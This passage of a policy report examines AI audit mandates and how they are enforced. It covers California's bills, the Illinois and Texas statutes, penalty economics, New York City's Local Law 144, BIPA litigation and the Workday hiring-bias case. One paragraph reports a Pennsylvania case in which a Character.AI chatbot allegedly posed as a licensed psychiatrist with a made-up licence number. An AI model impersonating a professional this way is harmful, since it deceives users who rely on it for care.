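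Legislators can limit new checks to substantial changes. AB 1018 defined a substantial modification as a new version or update that materially changes a system's uses or outputs, and required developers to evaluate their systems every year. Deciding which changes are material is hard. AB 1018 excluded fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on more data, although fine-tuning on one employer's past hiring decisions could easily make a fair tool biased. The bill partly addressed this by requiring developers to evaluate the foreseeable effects of fine-tuning in advance.

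For hiring software, test results would be a better trigger for a new audit. The vendor could run the same automated bias test on every update and call the auditor back only if a group's impact ratio moved by more than, say, 0.05. A frontier developer has no such number for most of its risks. But an audit of its controls goes out of date more slowly than an audit of a model, because the auditor checks how the company decides whether to release any update.

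No auditor can certify that a general-purpose model is safe, because people use the same model to write poems, plan diets and debug code, and no test could cover every use. So auditors have to answer a narrower question. Amodei's proposal covers four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A company that builds hiring software on the model would then be responsible for how the model behaves in hiring.

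That division is sensible, but it needs a rule about who is responsible after someone modifies the model. The trade associations asked for one in SB 53, arguing that a developer's duties should end once an unaffiliated company has substantially altered its model. Such a rule is fair to the developer only if the company that altered the model takes on those duties, which otherwise nobody would have.

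### One commission for every industry

A version of SB 813 from June 2026 would have created a seven-member state commission to write standards for AI audits. The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could understand health care, finance, transport, cybersecurity and education well enough to do this. It said established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which includes public comment and court review.

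The complaint about procedure was sound, but the complaint about expertise assumes that the commissioners would write every standard themselves. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has five members and can set standards for audits of banks, airlines and drug companies because it has staff and mainly regulates how auditors work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection similarly suggested that working groups draft individual standards for the full commission to consider.

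The bill's opponents got much of what they wanted. The final text, reproduced by GovBuddy, has no commission. Instead, the Government Operations Agency identifies existing standards, aligns its criteria with them where practicable, and convenes working groups. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law doesn't require members from fields such as nursing, recruiting or banking, so the groups will have knowledge of particular industries only if the agency chooses to invite people who have it. Engineers from the companies under assessment may also prefer standards their products already meet.

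The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still opposed the law and its companion, AB 1405. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the alliance objected that California was setting its own rules while national and international standards were still developing, which could add to the cost of differing state rules. OpenAI supported both laws.

### The audit clauses California removed

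Before passing those two laws, California's legislators repeatedly wrote compulsory audits into bills and then took them out.

| Bill | Subject | Audit in an earlier version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier models | Annual check that the developer follows its own safety plan | Became law in 2025 without audits |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Regular audits, with a public summary | Became law in 2025 without audits |
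| SB 503 | Bias in health care AI | Check of compliance, with a public summary | Lost its audits; apparently signed in September 2026 |
| AB 1064 | Children's use of companion chatbots | Regular audits | Lost its audits; vetoed in 2025 |

The entry for SB 503 is tentative. *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a new law requiring developers of clinical tools to take reasonable steps to reduce predictable bias, which matches the bill's content.

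We can't tell from a handful of bills whether an audit clause makes a bill more likely to fail, because the bills differed in many other ways. AB 1018 kept its audit clause and was still waiting for a Senate vote in July 2026. AB 1064 dropped its clause and failed anyway.

SB 53 is the best-documented case. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that an Assembly committee approved the bill by nine votes to none in July 2025 after adding the audits. Amendments on 5 September removed the audits. The California Legislature lists that removal first among 13 changes and gives no reason for it. The same amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

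For its article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, the San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, about the late amendments in general. He said he couldn't recall the details, and his office later declined to name the people and organisations involved. His staff did confirm that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance". The Senate Rules Committee released letters from interest groups but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff.

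The rest is inference. Industry pressure is a plausible cause, since Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that companies were complaining, mostly in private, about needless paperwork and exposure of trade secrets. Wiener may also have wanted to avoid another veto, because Newsom had rejected his stronger bill a year earlier. A third possible cause is the lack of qualified auditors and agreed standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection inferred this from the trade associations' letter about AB 1405, not from anyone who had removed a clause.

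That explanation fits SB 53 poorly. Its audits would not have started until 2030, more than four years after the law passed, and would have covered only a few very rich companies. They would have been compliance audits, which don't require an agreed measure of safety. Legislators who thought the audits were premature could have kept the date and used the years before it to build the framework. Politics therefore seems a more likely cause than unworkability, though nobody involved has confirmed this.

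The laws of September 2026 supply part of the missing framework. Once the state has criteria for assessors and a registry of auditors, opponents of a mandate will find it harder to argue that nobody knows who is qualified. They can still argue that audits cost small vendors too much, because a registry doesn't lower that cost.

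## Enforcement by regulators and attorneys general

If the earlier estimate is right, a frontier developer that skips its yearly audit saves about $14 million, unless a public body finds out and acts. In Illinois and Texas, only the attorney general can sue the company under the state's AI statute.

### From a report to a penalty

In Illinois, a case could start in several ways. Under the act passed by the Illinois General Assembly, developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Employees who work on safety can call the attorney general's workplace hotline. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials only have to review developers' reports. An audit report could also prompt a case, since a candid auditor could give the attorney general most of the evidence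 for one, except for what the company redacted.

If the evidence shows a breach, the attorney general sues, and the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. The penalty clause covers only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about new models, but the act sets no civil penalty for those that don't.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* sets out the stages in more detail:

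1. A consumer complains through the attorney general's website.
2. The attorney general can respond with a civil investigative demand, which compels the company to provide information such as the type of training data, the measures of performance and the system's known limitations. One complaint is enough, even without reasonable suspicion, as Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out.
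3. If the attorney general concludes that the company broke the law, the company gets a written notice and 60 days to fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies.
4. If the company doesn't do this, the attorney general can sue for penalties and for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it.
5. Once a court has found a violation, and if the attorney general recommends it, a state agency that licenses the company can suspend or revoke the licence or add a penalty of up to $100,000.

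This procedure would do little for someone rejected by the CV-screening software. The Texas definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, so a job applicant probably can't use the complaint system. A low impact ratio wouldn't prove a violation either, because the statute bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone are not enough to show intent.

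### What "exclusive" rules out

The Illinois act allows a civil action for its main penalty to be "brought exclusively by the Attorney General". If the attorney general decides not to sue, a person injured by a model, a competitor or a county prosecutor cannot bring that action instead. Chicago can't regulate frontier models through its own ordinance, because the act reserves that power to the state. Texas also overrides local rules on AI.

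Exclusive enforcement has limits, though. From 2027, a large developer must file a yearly statement in Illinois identifying its owners and a contact for officials. If it fails to file, the emergency management agency can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. The Illinois act also does not affect claims under other laws.

The Texas clause is broader. The codified version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *Texas § 552.101* (2026). Under it, the chapter provides no basis for a private lawsuit over a violation of the chapter "or any other law". A company would probably argue that this wording bars an injured person from citing a breach of the statute as evidence of negligence. A claim that rests entirely on an older discrimination law should survive, because it doesn't need the AI statute.

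### When breaking the law is cheaper

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh the expected punishment against the gain. For a company guided by cost alone, the rule is simple. If p is the chance that someone catches and penalises it, F is the penalty and C is the cost of complying, the company complies when

p × F > C

In Illinois, F is at most $1 million for a first violation, while the earlier estimate of C is $14.2 million, so the company would skip the audit even if it were certain to be caught. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Even the $3 million maximum for later violations is less than the auditor's fee alone, which is estimated at $4.25 million.

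A company that never hired an auditor has arguably breached only one duty, because the deadline for publishing the audit report runs from when the company receives it. The attorney general might still try to count the skipped audit as several violations. At the signing ceremony, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

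The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A company that went a year without an audit could then owe $365 million, so the audit would be worth buying if the chance of a full penalty were above about 4%. A daily penalty also gives the company a reason to comply after it has been caught, whereas in Illinois a company that has paid its $1 million has no further financial reason to act until the next audit is due.

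| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois frontier act | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general |
| Texas AI statute | $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured; $40,000 a day for a continuing one | State attorney general |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | $1,500 per violation per day | City |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | $1 million per violation per day | U.S. attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
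| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities |

These are maximums, and courts often award less. In Texas, a company can effectively avoid a penalty for its first curable violation by waiting for the notice and then fixing the violation within 60 days.

New York City has the opposite problem from Illinois. Its penalty is large enough to give employers a reason to get audited, but only if the city finds offenders. An employer that goes a year without a $10,000 bias audit could owe about $547,000, so the audit costs less than the expected penalty if the chance of a full penalty is above 2%.

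The formula also leaves out two costs that may matter more to a frontier developer than the penalty, the first of which is damage to its reputation. If news of a skipped audit lost the developer $50 million in contracts, getting caught would cost $51 million, and the audit would be worthwhile if the chance of getting caught were above 28%. That chance would be close to 100%, because there are few frontier developers and anyone could see that the report was missing from the company's website. Concern for reputation will therefore probably give Illinois developers a stronger reason to hire auditors than the $1 million penalty. It is a weaker deterrent when outsiders can't see the breach, or when the company is a vendor of hiring software that the public has never heard of.

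The other omitted cost is an injunction. If a model brings in $200 million a month, an order to withdraw it for a month would cost the developer far more than any penalty Illinois can impose. Texas law expressly allows injunctions. The Illinois act mentions only monetary penalties, although the attorney general might get an injunction under consumer protection law if the developer had misled the public.

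An attorney general can also use a settlement to impose outside audits on a company that no statute requires to have them. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Privacy, Security and AI Enforcement Report* (2026), a law firm's tracker of state enforcement, describes a Massachusetts case against a billing company that had exposed patients' data. The company paid $515,000 and had to accept continuing independent assessments of its security.

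### Why give the job to officials

Officials can act before anyone is hurt, whereas a private claimant usually needs an injury to sue. An attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that skipped an audit, even if its models have harmed nobody. Acting early matters most for catastrophic risks, because no developer could pay compensation for a pandemic that did $5 trillion of damage.

The Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would go further by suspending or restricting a model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order could last up to 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day.

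Confidentiality is another advantage of public enforcement. An audit report might explain how a thief could copy a model's weights. Illinois exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests, so an attorney general who obtained them could study the weakness without exposing it to attackers. A court can also protect secrets in a private lawsuit, but lawyers and experts on both sides would see them.

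An official can also decide which breaches matter. When a developer misses two of the monthly safety tests it promised, an attorney general might accept a new schedule if the company reported the lapse itself, but sue if it forged the records. A private plaintiff who can collect a fixed sum for each violation has less reason to distinguish between the two. Because one office handles every case in the state, companies can learn from its settlements what it considers serious. Its staff would also see every large developer's reports and notice when one company's tests were much weaker than the others'.

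All of this depends on the office having enough skilled people and wanting to use them.

### The audit of New York City's enforcement

The best evidence on how a public body enforces an AI audit duty comes from a review published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies. The review examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025.

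Timko and Schmidt describe how the audit was done in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city bodies and read the department's policies. They tested the online complaint process and called the city's 311 line, posing as people with complaints about hiring tools. They also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published bias audits.

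The department had found one problem among the 32. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same 32, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law, and some may belong to the same company. But the difference suggests that the department had not looked very hard. According to DLA Piper, it had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

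The complaint system worked no better. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The percentage is rough because there were only 12 calls, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance blog, which also reports that the department received two complaints in two years.

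Two complaints are almost no evidence of how many employers were complying, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software scored her CV, let alone whether an auditor has tested it. The department's review of published audits couldn't measure compliance either, because the department had taken the 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits. An employer that had posted nothing would not have been among them, so the companies that had done most to comply got the most scrutiny.

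The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, check that employers renew their audits every year, and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate.

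However, the agency declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals probably matter more than its promises, because a better complaint form helps only people who know they have something to complain about, and an agency that doesn't search for violations has little basis for saying they are uncommon.

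A basic search would also take little staff time. In the study by Wright and colleagues, students checked 391 employers in less than 200 hours, or about five weeks' work for one person. A similar search would give the department a list of employers to question.

### What attorneys general did in 2026

State attorneys general have broader powers than a city department, and their work on AI appears to be growing quickly. Troutman Pepper Locke counted 12 "enforcement activities" on AI in the first four months of 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025 and nine in 2024.

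But the tracker counts published guidance and statements of priorities alongside investigations and lawsuits. Seven of the 12 were guidance, advisories or similar announcements, and another was a letter from 42 states to Congress about chatbot safety and warning labels. At most four, then, were aimed at particular companies. Of the dataset's 307 entries, which go back to 2020, only four are labeled as algorithmic bias and three as automated decision-making.

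The tracker's figures on money also need care, because it gives a settlement total of $560,000 for January to April 2026 but describes settlements of $12.75 million in California and $12.2 million in Alabama in the same period. Its longer record is more useful. Of 259 investigations and other actions against companies, 63 led to a payment, though some of the rest may still be open. The median payment, excluding the 12 settlements of $40 million or more, was $530,000. That would be 13% of the small CV-screening vendor's yearly revenue of $4 million, but negligible for a frontier developer.

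Officials can sometimes act against AI companies under laws that weren't written for AI. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State brought a case against Character.AI, a chatbot company, under the law on professional licences, according to a mid-year review by Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). One of the company's chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and supplied a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. Anyone who talks to such a chatbot can save the conversation as evidence, but bias in a ranking of job applicants doesn't appear in any one conversation, so an official would need the vendor's records or an auditor's report to find it.

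Enforcement can also change with an election. Thirty states and the District of Columbia had attorney general races in 2026. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, had won her previous race by fewer than 280 votes. If a statute lets only one official enforce it, a successor who considers audits pointless can stop enforcing the audit requirement without persuading the legislature to repeal it. Federal policy on discrimination has shifted in this way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its fair-lending rule, though New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that state law can still prohibit it.

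Budget problems are easier to fix than political ones. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that attorneys general have obtained more money for antitrust cases and hired lawyers who used to work for federal agencies. States could do the same for AI if legislators funded it. Illinois will charge large developers for the emergency management agency's costs of administering the frontier act, but the fee clause doesn't clearly fund the attorney general's lawyers, who have to bring the cases.

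### National authorities in the EU

Public enforcement matters even more in the EU, because a company that develops hiring software assesses its own product. A national market surveillance authority will usually be the first outsider with the power to check that assessment. It can demand documents, order corrections and take a system off the market, and a rejected applicant can complain to it.

Member states had to designate these authorities by 2 August 2025, and many, including Germany, missed the deadline. The EU postponed the rules on hiring software to December 2027, partly because of such delays, so the authorities have not yet enforced them.

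The extra time will help only if governments use it to hire people who can examine the software. For a small company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, so a vendor with sales of €4 million would face at most €120,000. If meeting the requirements costs €29,000, as estimated earlier, a vendor guided by cost alone would comply only if it expected at least a one-in-four chance of the full fine. That is far higher than the chance employers faced from New York's department.

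## Private rights of action: how they work and what they have done

A private right of action would let people other than the Illinois attorney general sue a developer that skipped its audit. Whether they would sue depends on a few clauses. If plaintiffs can recover too little, they may never sue, but if they can recover too much, a company can face financial ruin over a missing form.

### What makes a lawsuit worth bringing

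Suppose a law requires the CV-screening vendor to be audited and lets rejected applicants sue if it isn't. The vendor skips the audit, and its software wrongly rejects an applicant. An interview would have given her a 10% chance of a job worth $5,000 more than the one she later found, so her expected loss is about $500. A lawsuit would take her lawyer perhaps 300 hours, which would cost $120,000 at $400 an hour.

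If the law allows only actual damages, which compensate a loss the claimant can prove, this case isn't worth bringing. With statutory damages of $1,000, she wouldn't have to prove the $500 loss, but the award would be far less than the lawyer's fee. A clause that makes a losing company pay the claimant's lawyer helps more, although the lawyer still earns nothing if the claim fails.

A class action can make small claims worth a lawyer's time. If 10,000 rejected applicants sue together for $1,000 each, the claim is worth $10 million, and a lawyer who expects a quarter of that can justify spending thousands of hours on it. A judge must first certify the class, which means finding that the members' claims have enough in common for one court to decide them together.

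An arbitration clause can undo all of this by requiring each claimant to go alone before a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court held that companies can generally enforce arbitration clauses that bar class actions, even if state law forbids such bars. Congress could void the clauses for AI disputes, as the U.S. Senate bill would, but a state that tried would probably lose in court.

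The law also has to define who can sue, such as anyone whose rights the company breached or only people the breach injured. It may also require claimants to warn the company first and give it time to fix the problem. This works reasonably well for a missing audit, which the company can still commission, but does little for a rejected job applicant, because by then the employer has filled the job.

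*2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (Ryan, Vance and Boley, 2026) describes five bills, pending in January 2026, that combined these clauses in very different ways.

| Bill | Who could sue | Damages | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, companion chatbots | Minors and their guardians | Up to $10,000 per violation | One year to sue; only the state can seek punitive damages |
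| Michigan, chatbots for minors | Minors who suffered actual harm, and their guardians | Damages, including punitive damages | The attorney general can seek a penalty without any harm |
| Vermont, data privacy | Consumers | Statutory and punitive damages | Notice to the attorney general and a demand letter first; companies with revenue under $25 million exempt |
| Minnesota, chatbot disclosure | Individuals | Actual damages, and statutory damages of up to $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can also enforce |
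| New York, personalised pricing | Consumers, employees and labour organisations | Actual damages or at least $5,000 per violation, with possible tripling | Class actions expressly allowed |

The meaning of "per violation" can matter more than the dollar figure. For a shop that showed 100 personalised prices to each of 1,000 customers, the New York minimum would come to $5 million if each customer counted as one violation and $500 million if each price did.

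A bill's own enforcement clause may also omit some of the people who can enforce it. Ryan and colleagues cite a Minnesota pricing bill that leaves enforcement to the attorney general, although another state law effectively lets individuals enforce it too.

### A missing audit in federal court

A claimant in federal court also needs standing, which *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) makes hard to establish for someone whose only complaint is a missing audit. The credit bureau TransUnion sold businesses an alert that flagged people whose names matched a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, but the alert compared only first and last names. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because of a false match, and he sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

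TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of the class members. The Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that only those people could recover damages, because they had suffered a concrete injury, similar to defamation. TransUnion had not sent the alerts in the other 6,332 people's files to anyone. Congress had given them a right to sue, but it can't turn a harmless breach into an injury by statute. The Court compared them to a woman who drives home near a reckless driver and arrives safely. Goldberg and Hansen quote that passage in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a 2025 paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank.

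For a job applicant, the likely results are:

| What she can show | Standing in federal court |
|---|---|
| The vendor had no audit, but she got the interview | None |
| The vendor had no audit, and she can't tell whether the software scored her | Probably none |
| The software rejected her, and an audit would probably have led to a fix | Yes, for damages |
| She will soon apply to other employers that use the software, and it will probably mark her down again | Perhaps, for a court order but not for damages |

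The third row is harder to prove than it looks. New York City's law sets no minimum impact ratio, so the lack of an audit there may have made no difference to her. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the auditor would have looked for a less harmful method, so she could better argue that an audit would have helped.

She might instead complain that she never got to read the audit summary. Courts sometimes treat missing information as an injury, but after *TransUnion* she would have to show that not having it harmed her.

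A federal appeals court decision, *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), suggests how federal judges might treat lawsuits over audits. A woman had used her fingerprint to buy snacks from a vending machine at work. The court let her sue in federal court over the company's failure to get her consent, but not over its failure to publish a policy on deleting fingerprints, because the company owed that duty to the public in general. A duty to have an audit looks more like the duty to publish a policy, so federal courts might not let individuals sue over a missing audit.

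State courts don't have to follow these rules, so a state legislature can let people sue over a missing audit even if they suffered no other injury, as long as the state's courts allow it. If the company moves such a case to federal court, the judge will usually send it back.

### When private enforcement should work

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits over harm with safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits have the advantage when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and they cost little to run because courts get involved only after someone is hurt. Regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is spread thinly across many people, slow to appear or hard to trace.

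A frontier developer understands its models better than any official, which favours liability over regulation. But if a pandemic would do $5 trillion of harm and the developer is worth $50 billion, it can pay for at most 1% of the harm. Liability also works poorly against the CV-screening vendor, because the people it harms don't know they were harmed, so they don't sue. Shavell's argument therefore supports safety rules for both companies, but it doesn't settle who should enforce them.

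William Landes and Richard Posner took up that question in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975). Under the deterrence formula described earlier, a government can save on investigators by catching fewer offenders and fining each one more. Suppose the right expected penalty for a breach is $1,000, so the government sets a $10,000 fine and catches 10% of offenders. If private enforcers can keep the fine, many will pursue offenders. Once they raise the share caught to 60%, the expected penalty is $6,000, and companies start to avoid harmless activities that look risky.

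Mitchell Polinsky showed in 1980 that private enforcers can also do too little, because they ignore any breach that would cost more to prove than they could recover. For this reason, the applicant with a $500 loss would not sue.

As a compromise, the law professor Matthew Stephenson proposed in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2005) that the agency responsible for a law should decide when private people may sue over it. The agency knows where it is short of staff and where lawsuits would disrupt its dealings with companies, and it can change course faster than a legislature. New York City's experience is a reason for caution, because its department could have used help but saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and would probably have kept private claimants out.

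### Fifteen years of fingerprints in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 is the main test of these predictions. It requires a company to get written consent before collecting someone's fingerprint or face scan. Its section on lawsuits, *740 ILCS 14/20* (Illinois General Assembly), lets "any person aggrieved" recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if greater, plus lawyers' fees.

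Few people sued under BIPA at first. Then Stacy Rosenbach sued the amusement park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. She didn't allege that anyone had misused the thumbprint, and in 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that she didn't need to. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), a pro-business group, the court ruled that the company's failure to follow the statute was enough to make her son "aggrieved". Goldberg and Hansen cite a count of nine BIPA cases in the year before the ruling, 134 in the year after and more than 200 the year after that.

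Two further rulings in February 2023 increased companies' potential liability. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, the court gave claimants five years to sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve for Defendants* (2023). Latrina Cothron, the plaintiff in *Cothron v. White Castle*, managed a restaurant for the hamburger chain and had to scan her fingerprint to see her payslips and use a computer. The court held by four votes to three that a new claim arose with every scan, according to Lewis Brisbois' *Illinois Supreme Court Affirms BIPA Claims Accrue with Each Separate Violation* (2023).

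White Castle estimated that it could owe up to $17 billion to 9,500 employees, or about $1.8 million each. At $5,000 per scan, an employee would reach that amount after 358 scans, or roughly a year and a half of scanning once per working day.

| How the court counts | At $1,000 | At $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Once per employee | $9.5 million | $47.5 million |
| 358 scans per employee | $3.4 billion | $17 billion |

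White Castle was unlikely to have to pay $17 billion. The court observed that damages under the act are discretionary, and the law firm HMB explains that a judge could therefore choose an award that compensates employees and deters violations without destroying the business. White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per employee. But a company deciding whether to settle can't count on a judge to choose a lower award, and many settled without a trial. Facebook paid $650 million over its face-tagging feature, Google paid $100 million and TikTok paid $92 million.

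BIPA awards can be very large even when each person is counted only once. In the first BIPA jury trial, in 2022, the jury found that the railway BNSF had violated the act 45,600 times, once for each driver whose fingerprints it had scanned. The judge awarded $5,000 for each violation, a total of $228 million. After *Cothron*, the judge kept the finding of liability but ordered a new trial on damages, according to Crowell & Moring's *Biggest Illinois Decisions of 2023* (2023). BNSF then settled for $75 million.

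### The 2024 amendment and what followed

In August 2024 Illinois changed the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same fingerprint from the same person in the same way commits one violation, for which that person can recover at most once. A parallel clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 740. Civil Liabilities § 14/20. Right of action*, applies the same limit to repeated disclosure to the same recipient. An employee whose company took her fingerprint and passed it to a payroll firm might still argue that she is owed two payments, one for the collection and one for the disclosure, but not a payment for each scan.

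Lawyers responded as Landes and Posner would have predicted. Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026) reports a surge of filings between the legislature's vote and the governor's signature, while the larger sums still seemed available.

That rush may have gained them little. On 1 April 2026, in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, a federal appeals court reversed three trial judges and applied the limit to cases that were already pending. Reginald Clay said he had scanned his fingerprint about 1,500 times to enter the railway's premises. *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*, by Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, puts his claim at $7.5 million if each scan counted and at most $5,000 if all the scans counted as one. The court reasoned that the amendment changed the remedy but not the companies' duties, and under Illinois law such a change can apply to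 old cases. Maatman and his co-authors, who defend companies in these lawsuits, call the ruling a watershed win.

State courts may disagree, since a federal court's reading of Illinois law doesn't bind them. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that Illinois appellate courts had not addressed the question. The ruling could also send more cases to state courts, because federal courts generally hear state-law class actions only if more than $5 million is at stake. A class of 2,000 employees with 500 negligent scans each would once have claimed $1 billion, at $1,000 per scan. At $1,000 per person, it claims $2 million and stays in state court.

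The amendment has made these cases cheaper but hasn't ended them. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reported that experts expected settlements to shrink. But in June 2026, a federal judge let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app go ahead (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*). In August, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case against Samsung because users hadn't plausibly alleged that the company held their data (Law360, *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*).

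### What companies did differently

The number of settlements doesn't show whether people's fingerprints are safer, and there is no good before-and-after measurement of how many Illinois employers began asking for consent. White Castle did start asking in 2018, about a decade after the law required it.

Some large companies changed their products. Facebook agreed to leave face recognition off unless a user turned it on, and in November 2021 it announced it would shut the system down and delete the face data of more than a billion people. It cited growing social concern and uncertain regulation. The lawsuit probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

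The clearest result came from a lawsuit that sought no damages. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition database from photographs it found online. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to most private companies nationwide. A separate class action sought money, which Clearview didn't have, so the lawyers negotiated a 23% stake in the company instead. An appeals court vacated that deal in July 2026. It called the benefits for the nationwide class "meager", according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, and said a representative of that class should have agreed to them first.

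Other companies kept products or features out of Illinois. Sony doesn't sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises faces, and Google switched off a face-recognition feature of its home cameras in the state. The act allows these products if the company gets consent, so their absence may be the overdeterrence that Landes and Posner feared, though people who dislike face recognition at home will count it as a success.

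### Workday, and discrimination law without an AI statute

Private lawsuits over AI can rely on existing rights to sue. The most important hiring case rests on decades-old discrimination laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. He sued Workday itself in 2023. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which brought a software vendor within laws written mainly for employers.

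In May 2025 Lin allowed a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. People must opt in to a collective action, while a class action normally includes everyone who doesn't opt out. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for allowing a collective action at that stage as low. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Lin rejected the argument that the tools' effects might vary too much between employers, because Mobley had alleged a single policy of using Workday's AI to score and screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined the action.

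The case has moved slowly since then. In January 2026, a week before their deadline to seek class certification, the plaintiffs asked for six more months and blamed Workday for late and incomplete documents, according to a Northern District of California order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026). The judge accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of unreasonable delay. The lawyers disputed this, and Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reported that they were talking to the AARP Foundation and others about joining the case. Mealey's *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (2026) reported that in April the two sides were still arguing over whether an appeals court should rule early on whether the age claim was legally possible.

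On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, adds that Lin let plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications.

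Workday's latest filings, from 10 November, ask Lin to refuse nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its main arguments:

- for most of the 15,000 people who joined, there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored them;
- applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't;
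- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages;
- recruiters at each employer made the decisions, so a court would have to examine them job by job.

These are one side's arguments, but they show how hard it is to sue over software that applicants can't see. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. By then the case will be four years old, and no court will have decided whether the software discriminates.

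### Chatbots: deaths first, then statutes

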